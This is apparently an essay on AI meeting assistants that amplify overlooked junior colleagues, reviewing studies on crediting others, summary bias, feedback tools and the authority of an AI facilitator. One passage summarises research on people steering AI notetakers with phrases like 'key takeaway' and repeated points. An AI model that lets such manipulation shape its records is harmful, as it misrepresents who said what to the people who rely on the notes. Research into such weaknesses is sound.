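Suppose the developer reports under her own name that login fails on older phones, and the manager answers "right, next item". Prompting her again wouldn't help because she has already spoken, and an anonymous channel would come too late. She needs someone to bring the group back to her point.

Amplification means repeating, endorsing or crediting someone else's contribution so that the group attends to it. Women on President Obama's staff made the practice well known. According to a 2016 report in The Washington Post, when one of them made an important point, others repeated it and credited her, which made it hard for the men in the room to overlook the point or claim it as their own.

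An assistant amplifies a point when it repeats what someone has already told the group and credits them, as in "The developer reported that login fails on older phones, and nobody has replied." In elicitation, the assistant asks for a point nobody has made yet ("Does anyone know of a fault?"). In relaying, it passes on a point that the author hasn't put to the group, often without naming them. In advocacy, the assistant itself argues the case, for instance by saying that the fault should delay the release.

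An assistant can repeat a point and credit the person who made it without having a view about Friday, so both are compatible with process neutrality. Endorsing the point ("she's right, this is serious") takes a side. However, the best evidence for amplification comes from people who both credited and endorsed a colleague's idea.

### Credit from a colleague

*Amplifying Voice in Organizations* (Bain, Kreps and colleagues, 2021) defines amplification as publicly endorsing another person's contribution and crediting that person. The researchers tested it in two experiments and a field study, with more than 2,760 people in the United States.

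In the first experiment, 1,188 people read the transcript of a sales meeting at a fictional insurance company. Two employees each offered an idea, and a third ignored both. Depending on the version, the first employee then endorsed the second one's idea, offered another idea or stayed quiet. Roddel (2021) reports in *Peers who boost marginalized voices help others, and themselves, study shows* that readers rated both employees higher in status when the first endorsed the second one's idea. The second employee gained as much when the idea warned of a problem as when it suggested an improvement, so endorsement may also help a developer who reports a fault.

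Another 1,501 people listened to a similar meeting in which each of the two employees was either a high-status man or a low-status woman. The first employee had higher status after endorsing the colleague than after promoting their own earlier idea, staying silent or offering a new idea, whatever the mix of men and women.

The field study took place at a nonprofit that serves people with developmental disabilities. Its director selected 22 of the 77 employees, who she believed had less influence than they should. The researchers trained those 22 in amplification. Two weeks later, their status had risen, while the other employees' status had not changed.

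The experiments were large and their results consistent, but the participants were outsiders judging strangers, with no plan of their own to defend. The field study is weaker because the other 55 employees aren't a fair comparison. The director chose the 22 for their lack of influence, and people chosen at a low point often recover a little anyway.

All the amplifiers were also human. If the tester endorses the developer's report, the team learns that a second person takes it seriously, and the tester gains some standing too. An assistant's endorsement would provide neither benefit, and colleagues may find a machine easier to ignore. The assistant might therefore do more good by telling the tester privately that nobody has answered the developer, and letting him decide what to do. The manager would be an even better amplifier, because the team would see her welcome bad news. Bain and colleagues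 tested neither arrangement.

Speaking up brings less status to some people than to others. McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Consequences of Voice*, studied cadets at the US military academy at West Point and then ran an experiment with a recorded meeting. Men who suggested improvements gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders. Women who did the same gained less, and people of either sex who pointed out problems gained little. These results suggest that the developer would get little credit for reporting the fault by herself.

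Amplification seems to help in the cases where speaking up doesn't, since Bain and colleagues found that it benefited women as much as men. But if it raises everyone's status equally, it doesn't reduce the gap between them. To narrow the gap, an assistant would have to amplify some people more than others, and their colleagues could fairly ask how it chose. It is easier to defend a rule that the assistant returns to any substantive point that got no reply, whoever made it. If groups mostly ignore juniors, this rule will mostly help juniors, but it would also help a new manager whom everyone ignores in favor of the senior engineer.

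### A robot that ignored the doctor

Kazuki Komura, Kumi Ozaki and Seiji Yamada tested a stronger method on people with real differences in rank. Their study, *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2024), involved ten groups in Japan, each with one experienced doctor and two medical students or junior doctors. The experienced doctors averaged 40 years old and the juniors about 24.

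Each group held three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine, such as how to explain it to a reluctant patient. A child-like robot, 28 centimeters tall, stood on the table and behaved differently each time, in random order:

- In one discussion it ignored the doctor. It turned toward whichever junior was speaking, and once a minute it faced the junior who had spoken least, opened its hands and asked, "What do you think?"
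- In another it did the same for all three people.
- In the third it didn't move.

Turning toward a speaker is a mild, wordless form of amplification, while the question is elicitation. The experiment can't separate their effects.

The robot's behavior affected how long the doctors spoke. An overall test of the three conditions gave p = .026, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than 3% of the time, though the test doesn't show which conditions differ. Doctors tended to speak for less time when the robot ignored them than with equal treatment (p = .053) or a motionless robot (p = .089), but neither difference was significant at the usual .05 level. The juniors' speaking time didn't differ significantly between any two conditions, and nobody's number of turns changed significantly.

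The title therefore claims more than the data show. Komura and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they call for more refined research. They had planned for only enough groups to detect a large effect, so they may well have missed a modest effect of the robot.

Doctors were about equally satisfied in all three conditions (p = .716). The researchers think this suggests that a robot could restrain a dominant person without annoying them, but a study with ten doctors could easily have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction.

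Surprisingly, when the robot stayed still, juniors were more satisfied in groups where speaking time was less equal (r = .674, p = .032). Komura and colleagues suggest that juniors found it stressful to start talking, and that the robot relieved this stress when it was active. One participant wrote that its prompts had made it easier to break a silence. Another possibility is that juniors enjoyed listening to a doctor who knew the subject. But the result could also be a coincidence, because it is one correlation among ten groups and the researchers looked for it in each of the three conditions. At most, it is a reason not to use equal speaking time as a measure of how well a meeting served its junior members.

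### An AI that challenged the majority

An assistant can also help a junior without mentioning them, by questioning the view that everyone else holds. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 Koreans in 12 groups. As in the team's later experiment with private messages, three "seniors" in each group controlled a quarter of the "junior's" possible pay, and the instructions put the two sides at odds.

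Each group made one decision without AI and one with a "devil's advocate", a program that posted counterarguments to the majority view. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
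| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors, and more for juniors. Psychological safety and workload did not change significantly for either group, so the paper's mention of "promising outcomes in psychological safety" is too favorable. Even with the AI, juniors felt much less safe and less satisfied than seniors.

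One junior explained the benefit by saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." That is company for a dissenter rather than credit. The AI made up its own arguments, so it couldn't improve anyone's reputation for having good ideas. (In the later experiment, juniors responded much worse when the AI passed off their private messages as its own.)

It is also unclear whether the AI led to better decisions, since neither task had a correct answer. One senior member reported finding the AI a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignoring it. A junior member thought the group should save its energy and do without the AI if the outcome would be the same either way.

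### Who gets into the notes

When an assistant writes the minutes of a meeting, it amplifies some people and not others by deciding which points to keep, whose names to attach and whose wording to use. People are less likely to notice what the minutes leave out than to notice a robot turning its back on them or a chatbot arguing with them, particularly if they missed the meeting.

An assistant could leave the developer out even if it has no bias toward rank. If it summarizes the half-hour meeting in ten lines and divides the space in proportion to speaking time, the manager gets about five lines and the developer a third of a line.

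Researchers have found other patterns in who gets left out. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech. The reconstruction was poor if the summary omitted a speaker's argument or credited it to someone else.

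Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, favored people who spoke near the end and left out many who spoke in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. The Claude models also represented speeches in other languages less faithfully than those in English, even when they worked from official translations, perhaps because the translations had already lost some of the original meaning. The developer speaks English in meetings, so the language result applies to her only loosely.

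These models are more than a year old, and a parliamentary speech is longer and tidier than a remark in a meeting. But if assistants have similar biases, the speaking order affects the meeting notes as well as the discussion. According to Read AI's *Power dynamics in meetings report 2026* (2026), which draws on 159,870 meetings, senior leaders often speak first, though Read AI sells meeting software and so has an interest in finding such problems. If senior leaders do speak first, a model that favors early speakers would also favor senior ones, even without information about rank. Letting juniors speak first would help the developer if the model favors early speakers, but a model that neglects the middle of a discussion could leave the designer and the tester out of the notes.

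None of this directly shows that AI notes favor managers, because Cunningham and colleagues compared speakers by order, language and party, not by rank or airtime. A company could test this itself by giving the assistant the same transcript twice, with the manager's and the developer's names and job titles swapped the second time, and comparing whose points appear in the notes.

Holding an unpopular view is a disadvantage too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and tested how well 18 models summarized them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. A meeting summary might do the same to the developer's view if the other four people want to release on Friday.

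Telling the model to be fair doesn't reliably fix this. When Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, the bias by speaking order stayed the same. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) had more success, especially with larger models, using instructions that make a model consider how often opinions occur. But frequency is a poor guide to how important a fault is when only one person has seen it.

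Changing the procedure worked better in the parliamentary study. The model first listed the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in each speech separately. It then combined the lists by category and wrote the final summary from them. This reduced the bias by speaking order in all five models but did little for speakers of other languages. A meeting assistant could likewise write one line for every point before deciding which to cut.

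An assistant could also quote people instead of paraphrasing them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies methods that pick a few representative opinions word for word. One standard of fairness it considers, justified representation, guarantees a place to any large enough group that agrees on something. If $n$ people take part and the notes have room for $k$ quotations, "large enough" means at least

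$$\frac{n}{k}$$

people who all approve of the same statement. At least one of them must then approve of a quotation in the notes. With five people and two quotations, the threshold is 2.5, so it takes three people to be sure of a place. The developer can be sure of one by herself only if the notes include five quotations. Proportional fairness suits a summary of what people want better than a list of what might go wrong. For risks, the assistant should simply record every one that somebody raised, along with any answer.

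Companies that buy or build these tools may not notice such failures, because common tests of summaries barely measure who said what. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with three people discussing whether to spend money on doughnuts. A summary that swapped the supporter's and opponent's views scored 0.72 on a widely used metric, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

Even notes that include a point can credit the wrong person. If the senior engineer restates the developer's report in smoother English, an assistant may credit the report to him. The University of Utah's David Eccles School of Business, where one of Bain's co-authors works, lists misplaced credit among the problems that amplification can correct. An assistant can correct it by writing an accurate note, such as "The developer reported the fault, and the senior engineer agreed."

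To credit junior members correctly, the assistant has to know who is speaking. *OSynth* (2026) found that AI notes assigned tasks to people more accurately when the system had documents such as a member list and recordings of members' voices. A new hire whose voice hasn't been recorded could therefore lose credit more often than her colleagues. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), four participants also found that AI recaps had given them the wrong pronouns, which happened more often to people with non-Western names.

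How a transcript is displayed also affects whose words people remember. In virtual-reality meetings described in *Since U Been Gone* (2025), people who relied on one central transcript panel often struggled to recall what quieter members had said. Attaching each person's words to their avatar seemed to help.

People can influence the notes on purpose as well. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect employees to learn phrases such as "key takeaway", repeat their points and speak early so that the AI includes what they say. This takes fluency and confidence, which the senior engineer has and the developer lacks. Two of the defenses that Evron and Schneier suggest would make matters worse for juniors. Weighting remarks by the speaker's role would give senior people more influence over the notes, and favoring consensus would penalize anyone who objects alone.

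*AutoMeet* (2025), a study of AI minutes in car engineering, favors having the convener revise the draft because this catches errors and makes people trust the result. But a manager who can edit the notes before others see them could also remove a developer's awkward warning. If everyone can see her changes, the team still benefits from her corrections and the developer can object to a deletion.

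### When amplification does harm

The developer may be wrong, for instance if login failed only because her test phones had an outdated copy of the app. Participants in Bain and colleagues' experiments rated the same idea as better when somebody had amplified it, so an assistant that endorsed her warning could make her mistake more convincing. The team would learn nothing from the assistant's endorsements if it endorsed everything juniors said, but to endorse only the good points, it would have to judge the substance of the discussion, which a neutral chair shouldn't do.

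The assistant can avoid this by repeating the claim as something to check: "The developer reports that login fails on older phones. Can anyone try it now?" This gets the others to consider her claim without telling them what to believe. It may raise her status less than an endorsement would, but it also does her less harm if she is wrong. The notes should then say that the team found the cause, and needn't mention whose phones they were.

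A different problem arises if the manager punishes people who bring bad news. Everybody at the meeting heard the developer, so repeating her name there reveals little. But the notes may go to the manager's boss, and people can search them a year later. A written record might protect her by proving she gave a warning, but it might also give the manager a reason to resent her, because it proves the manager ignored it.

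An assistant can't predict which will happen, so it should ask her privately before it sends the notes. Until she answers, it can record the fault and the evidence without her name. It would have to leave names off the senior engineer's objections too, or readers would soon realize that an objection without a name came from a junior member.

Some ideas aren't ready for the group. The developer might stay on the call after the manager leaves to ask the designer whether the company should stop supporting older phones, because she isn't sure and wants one colleague's reaction first. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes assistants that stay in a meeting after some people have left, record what the others say and email the transcript to the whole team. The article is about gossip and insults, but an assistant designed to give juniors credit could do similar damage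 by listing the developer's half-formed idea under "Proposals" with her name beside it. The assistant should amplify only what someone has said to the whole group, and stop recording when the convener closes the meeting.

The manager can be wronged too. Komura and colleagues told participants that the robot might move but not how, so the doctors didn't know that it would ignore them. Ignoring people is an old way of putting them down, and the researchers suggest that the doctors may have spoken for less time because they felt unrecognized. Their steady satisfaction doesn't make this fair, since people can't complain about treatment they haven't noticed. A manager who did notice would have good reason to distrust everything else the assistant did. She might also have stopped talking before she told the team something it needed to hear, such as the penalty in the contract.

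The virtual co-host that Houtti and colleagues built was more open. It showed the person who had talked most a chart comparing their speaking time with the average for the other members, excluding the host. It could single out somebody even in a nearly equal meeting, but that person could see the figures and disagree. The manager should at least know about such a feature, whether or not she has to agree to it. An assistant could also announce that it will acknowledge only each person's first point on every item. The manager and the senior engineer would both get fewer acknowledgments than they might like, but they would know why.

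## The assistant's own standing in the group

An assistant begins to direct people when it returns the group to an ignored point or asks the senior engineer to let the designer finish. It goes further when it tells the manager that her six minutes are up. If she stops talking, that doesn't show she had a duty to stop, since she may have done so only because head office reads the log.

### Being obeyed and having a right to be obeyed

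An authority is de facto if people treat its orders as binding, and legitimate if the orders actually bind them. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, distinguishes authority from power. Someone who gets you to eat bean sprouts by blackmail or bribery has changed what you do without exercising authority over you. Likewise, an assistant that mutes a manager's microphone after six minutes has power over her but hasn't given her an order.

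Orders also differ from requests. If the assistant asks, "Could the developer go next?", the manager can weigh the request against her reasons to keep talking, such as wanting to finish a point while everyone remembers it. A person who gives an order means it to replace that weighing. If the assistant had legitimate authority over turns and ended the manager's turn, she could still believe that her point mattered more, but she shouldn't keep talking for that reason.

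Most of the assistants that researchers have tested made requests, which anyone may do. Stanford's speaking queue is an exception because it controls the microphones. An assistant needs authority over the group only if it controls who speaks. A manager gets that authority from her position or the group's rules, but software has it only if someone delegates theirs.

### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority must serve the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for this:

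1. People act more in line with the reasons they already have by following the authority than by working out for themselves what to do. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. On the matter in question, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its orders on its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.

Hershovitz illustrates the first condition with medicine. A patient who knows nothing about drugs does better by following a doctor's orders. A doctor who falls ill may also do better by following a colleague who knows slightly less, because illness makes it hard to judge one's own case. An authority doesn't always need expertise. Drivers all have reason to keep to the same side of the road, and it hardly matters which, so an authority helps them if it can settle the question.

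Choosing a speaking order is partly like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone in the software team has reason to want one person talking at a time, and settling who goes next is often more important than picking the ideal person. An assistant can keep a queue without knowing anything about login pages. The manager knows more about the release than the assistant does, but, like a doctor judging her own illness, she is badly placed to notice that she has been talking for 16 minutes.

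The assistant's claim to authority is weaker once it does more than keep a queue. On Raz's view, an authority can be legitimate for some people and matters but not others. The assistant might have authority over when the tester speaks, but not over whether the manager gets two more minutes to explain the penalty in the contract, because she knows how long that takes. Under the second condition, it can't order the developer to give an opinion, since she has reason to decide for herself whether to speak her mind. Under the third, it can't cut a discussion short because the company rewards short meetings.

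Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds Raz's work inconsistent on whether they must also believe it, but a designer can act on the weaker requirement that they be able to know. Members can check a visible speaking queue but not a model's hidden estimate of who deserves the next turn.

Experiments could partly answer whether an assistant meets the first condition, but the obvious one is missing. It would compare groups that treat the assistant's directions as binding with groups that manage their own talk. Groups chose better with an assistant in the hiring study by Córdova and colleagues but not in the city study by Alsobay and colleagues, and members could ignore the assistant in both. For now, there is a good case for letting the assistant keep a simple queue, because that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but a poor case for letting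 it decide who has talked enough.

### Who chooses the chair?

Suppose head office imposes a speaking queue with a 45-second limit on one team, while another team votes for the same queue. Under the normal justification thesis, the rule has equal authority over both teams if it serves them equally well, but the first team can still complain that nobody asked them.

Hershovitz thinks the thesis fails in this kind of case because it doesn't capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate. In *The Role of Authority*, he argues more broadly that being able to play a useful role isn't enough to give anyone authority. For example, a visitor has no right to start chairing the software team's meeting, even if they would do it brilliantly.

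This suggests a democratic objection to an assistant that manages a group's discussion, which is that the members should choose who governs it. Kolodny's argument from social equality strengthens this objection. A program isn't anybody's superior, but the person who wrote its settings may be, and that person now decides how long the tester may speak without having to tell him in person.

A defender of Raz can reply that the second condition already covers this, since how colleagues talk to each other may be something they should decide for themselves. That helps only partly, because if the tester votes against the 45-second limit and loses, he isn't deciding for himself either. According to Kirby, consent in Raz's account can at most make the difference for an authority that already nearly meets the conditions, so clicking "accept" when the assistant joins a call would not give it a right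 to command.

The democratic objection is difficult to apply in a company, where the manager's right to run the meeting comes from her employer. Four employees can't vote that right away, although she can let them choose how the assistant behaves. The ballot has to be private, because a show of hands in front of her would be no freer than the discussion the assistant is supposed to improve. A majority can also be careless, and four fluent speakers might vote against the pauses that only the developer needs. The team could vote on matters such as the length of turns, as long as every member keeps some way of getting a point to the group, whatever the majority prefers.

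### Induced hypocrisy

An assistant with no right to give orders can still get people to apply their own standards to themselves. In the induced hypocrisy procedure, people endorse a norm and then recall breaking it. The mismatch makes them uncomfortable, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing their behavior. Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues tested this in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994). Students who recorded a talk in favor of condoms and also listed their own lapses were more likely to buy condoms afterwards than students who did only one of these.

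Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, built the procedure into a meeting assistant called Emily, which ran on a small OpenAI model. Their earlier co-host had shown hosts and heavy talkers how unequal a meeting was, and most of them explained the information away. Emily works between meetings instead:

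1. After a meeting, Emily asks each person privately for feedback, either for everyone or for one colleague. It passes on only what the person approves, without the name.
2. Just before the next meeting, Emily tells each person what feedback they received and helps them set a goal based on it. If colleagues sent nothing, Emily still suggests making sure that everyone can take part.
3. Emily asks the person to remember a time when they fell short of that goal.
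4. The goal stays on that person's screen during the meeting, where nobody else can see it.

If the developer wrote that the manager moves on before others have finished, the manager might, without being ordered to, set herself the goal of waiting for a reply before closing an item, and then recall saying "right, next item".

#### In the laboratory

The researchers first tested Emily on seven groups of people who already knew each other, 28 people in total. Each group spent up to 25 minutes on one task, gave feedback and took a break, then repeated the procedure with a second task. The tasks were ranking items for survival at sea and solving a murder mystery, and groups did them in different orders.

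To measure how unequally people spoke, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the speaking time of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people and $\bar{x}$ is their average speaking time. If everyone speaks for the same amount of time, $G$ is zero. For the software team, whose members spoke for 16, 7, 4, 2 and 1 minutes, $G$ is 0.47.

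Speaking time was more balanced in the second meetings, and Houtti and colleagues present this as an effect of Emily. But the difference was not statistically significant, whether they compared groups (p = .11) or individuals (p = .15). With only seven groups, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The questionnaire answers were clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median rating of how much Emily had influenced a person's participation rose from 0.13 to 0.75. People also rated the second meeting better for discussion quality, efficiency, teamwork and the effects of status, though not for communication. Their attachment to the group didn't change measurably.

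The meeting without the procedure always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice meeting on that platform. The researchers reduced two other risks by choosing people who knew each other and by showing them a message from Emily before the first meeting too, in case an AI's presence alone raised the ratings.

#### At a consulting firm

Houtti and colleagues then tested Emily at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. Ten people used it in their real meetings over three weeks, and nine gave interviews. Only four of the ten provided feedback; three gave only praise, and one offered substantive criticism. In the laboratory, 20 of 28 had given feedback, including suggestions for improvement. None of the ratings at the firm changed significantly.

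The employees said that questions about inclusion didn't suit a quick talk about the day's work, and that they were rushing between meetings with billable hours to fill. A simpler additional reason is that most of the meetings had only two people, usually someone overseeing a project and someone working under them. Removing the name from a comment protects nobody when only one person could have written it. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the developer would criticize her manager through Emily in a team of five.

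Some people still benefited from it by reflecting on their own conduct. One tried to get past Emily with the goal "get things done", but Emily steered the conversation to balanced participation, and the person took that goal seriously and kept it in mind during the meeting. A more senior participant realized that they had expected too much of a less experienced consultant for months, and resolved to go back to basics. The consultant benefited without having to complain, which most anonymous channels have not achieved. This is one person's account, though, and nobody measured how long the change lasted.

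### Why the buyers have the least reason to buy

Junior employees at the firm were quicker to see Emily's appeal than their superiors were. One said that putting an AI in the middle would avoid confrontation and so remove the risk of damaging a relationship. Senior people thought confrontation served a purpose. One argued that having to answer for criticism makes people think it through, and another that consultants who never learn to criticize their superiors will be unable to handle difficult clients.

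These reasons have some merit. In a direct conversation, a manager can say that she remembers the incident differently and ask what happened. Emily carries comments only one way, and several people at the firm worried that they couldn't judge whether to trust them. But direct criticism is much less risky for a senior person. A manager who tells a developer that her report was unclear risks an awkward minute, while a developer who tells the manager that she cuts people off risks her next pay rise. Someone who has always criticized people junior to them may honestly underestimate this difference.

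The benefits go mainly to junior staff, who can't buy the software, while those who can buy it get more unwelcome news and an extra conversation before meetings. Houtti and colleagues compare this with Wanda Orlikowski's 1992 study of Lotus Notes, an early program for sharing documents. In that study, leaders were keen on the program and employees were slow to use it. With Emily, junior staff are more enthusiastic than leaders.

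The best buyer for the tool may be the manager's boss, who doesn't lose face when the developer criticizes the manager and would like to hear about the login fault before customers do. But that boss may not want the same tool in their own meetings, and only a board could impose it on the head of the company. AI companies also have a reason to build what managers enjoy, such as a polite timekeeper. All this rests on interviews with nine people at one firm. Several of them described the firm as unusually open to feedback, and its personnel department already passed on comments between employees, so resistance could well be stronger elsewhere.

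### One norm for everyone

Houtti and colleagues worry that induced hypocrisy could make people more alike. The procedure treats some behavior as correct and any departure from it as a failure to live up to one's own values. If coworkers keep asking a thoughtful listener to say more, Emily would press that person to recall a time they "failed" to speak.

The worry is justified, even though the researchers told Emily to propose goals and never impose them. Emily suggests balanced participation whatever colleagues have said, and it did not simply accept "get things done". Another participant remembered Emily saying that an answer wasn't good enough. Perhaps that persistence is why the procedure worked. But when an employee agrees, one minute before a meeting, with a persistent assistant that the employer installed, it is hard to tell whether they have adopted a norm or just want to get to the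 meeting.

An assistant can press some norms more safely than others. A manager who adopts "I let people finish" only agrees not to get in anyone's way, which people from cultures with very different ideas about deference could accept, whereas "I speak in every meeting" commits a developer to a particular way of taking part. An assistant could limit the procedure to norms about not getting in other people's way. It should also accept "I don't want a goal today" as an answer, even though some people who would have welcomed a push will then go without a goal.

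### An assistant that takes up room

Unlike Emily, which stays out of the meeting itself, assistants that join the conversation use some of the time and attention they are supposed to free for others.

In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. The study put 80 undergraduates into 33 groups. Each group had 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI, a small Google model that played a team member named Clever Lamarr.

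SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI was the most talkative member of all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students also responded less to one another, averaging 0.065 on a measure of how much people take up what their teammates have said, against 0.098 in groups without the AI. Each student wrote less, even though groups with the AI had one fewer student. They felt lower in status and probably felt less belonging (4.58 against 5.27, a difference at the edge of significance). All of this was present from the start and didn't grow.

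The groups with an AI had a different number of humans from the groups without one, so group size may explain part of the gap. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. Students felt less valued in groups where it took a larger share of the conversation (r = −0.52), but that is a correlation across 16 groups. The researchers also did not test an AI as a facilitator.

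Other studies had different results on participation. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that AI teammates changed neither how much the humans wrote nor how evenly they shared the conversation. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) found that teams with an AI member divided their turns about as evenly as all-human teams but their words less evenly. A wordy AI that poses as a colleague plausibly silences people, but the evidence doesn't support saying that of every AI in a group.

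The facilitator in the city study posted 79 words every 90 seconds. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, each message would last about 32 seconds, so the assistant would be talking 35% of the time. In the software team's half-hour, that comes to ten and a half minutes, more than anyone except the manager. An assistant would leave more of the conversation to the humans if it asked one short question per item and let a colleague answer the developer, instead of thanking her and summarizing what she said.

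It may also help if the assistant sounds like a machine. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), the humans were most cohesive when an unhelpful AI had a robotic voice, apparently because they found it easy to treat it as an outsider. When an equally unhelpful AI sounded human, their cohesion was low.

#### Five weeks with the same assistant

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Irvine, examined an AI in a role closer to a facilitator's. It followed 48 students in 17 teams through five weekly sessions. In eight teams, the AI invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out contributions that others had ignored. In the other nine, it questioned quick agreement. The software limited the AI to roughly 30% of turns, which is more than an even share (25%) in a team of three students and an AI.

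Students rated the inviting version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet teams using it rated how well they worked together lower than the other teams did at first and higher by the end, a change that a one-meeting trial would not have shown.

Every team had an AI, so the study can't show that either version was better than none. The invitations may explain the improvement, but Nixon and colleagues also consider the possibility that students bonded over their irritation with the AI. Teams that found the AI less helpful did tend to improve more (r = .64).

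Students rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it said more, so a company that used such ratings to improve its product would push it to talk more. This is worrying because, in the July study, people tended to feel less valued when the AI talked more.

### Capture

Political scientists say a safeguard has been captured when the people it should restrain come to control it. An assistant meant to help quiet members is easy to capture, because its data would be as useful to a vindictive host as to a good one.

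| What the assistant knows | How it can help a host include people | How a boss can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking times | Noticing that the designer never finished a point | Writing "contributes little" in the developer's appraisal |
| Who raised objections | Going back to them for details | Leaving them out of the next meeting |
| Private feedback | Learning that meetings move too fast | Working out who complained |
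| Who declined to speak | Not asking them again | Treating silence as disloyalty |

Emily's design guards against some of this. The copy of Emily that talks to the manager isn't given the name of the person who sent a comment, so the manager can't get the name from it. But the whole system has to collect speaking times and store feedback, and in a commercial version the employer would probably hold the account.

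Senior people can capture the assistant without meaning to. Houtti and colleagues suggest that teams choose which kind of feedback the assistant asks for, and that managers and the personnel department give it guidelines on the company's feedback culture. They would also like it to know people's ranks, so that it can help a junior employee address a manager with suitable deference. These are sensible answers to the complaint that Emily didn't fit the firm, but each could let senior people make the assistant less likely to challenge them. If a manager who sincerely finds meetings too long sets it to ask about efficiency, it no longer asks who didn't get a chance to speak. If it is a little too deferential, it could turn "login fails on older phones" into "it might be worth another look at compatibility when convenient".

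### Safeguards

Rules that the group agrees in advance go furthest toward meeting the democratic objection. They have to be specific enough for someone to notice a breach. An example of such a rule is "the assistant asks once per item whether anyone objects, and never reports who declined to answer". Rules are weakest if the manager proposes them and asks whether everybody is happy. They also go out of date, because a model update can change how an assistant behaves while its instructions stay the same. A fixed date for a second private vote would help with both problems and give new members a say.

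Disclosing the assistant's settings takes little effort and meets Raz's demand that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Everyone should be able to read what the assistant has instructions to do, who wrote them and when they last changed. Nixon and colleagues recommend recording such changes during a study because people's opinions of an AI change with its behavior. In a workplace, the team could also see from the record if the manager had turned off the question about objections an hour before the release meeting, though disclosure couldn't make her turn it back on.

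The right to switch the assistant off protects people from a bad assistant better than from a bad boss. In Microsoft's Facilitator, only organizers and presenters can turn it off, so the manager could end the session as soon as the developer's fault came up. If all five members could turn it off, any of them could stop a recording that made them uneasy, but the senior engineer could also remove an assistant that keeps asking him to let others finish. It makes more sense to give different people control over different functions. Each member could stop the assistant's private messages to them without anyone knowing, any member could pause the recording, and only someone outside the meeting could turn off the question about objections.

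Logs open to all members make it harder to use the assistant secretly. If the manager asks it for a list of dissenters, everyone can see the request and the refusal, which is probably a better deterrent than the refusal alone. But a log that showed everything would expose the people it should protect. For example, it would reveal that the assistant had privately asked the developer whether she wanted to speak. The open log should cover instructions to the assistant, changes to its settings and whatever it tells the group, but not private messages, which belong to the member who took part in them.

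None of the four works well against an employer that is willing to break its own rules, because its administrator can usually access the stored data. The best protection against such an employer is to store little. The assistant could delete speaking times when the meeting ends and never attach names to feedback. But then a host couldn't see that the designer has gone unheard for three months, and an employee would lose evidence that might have supported a complaint. Members could keep a copy of their own figures, which would let the designer show the pattern if he chose to.
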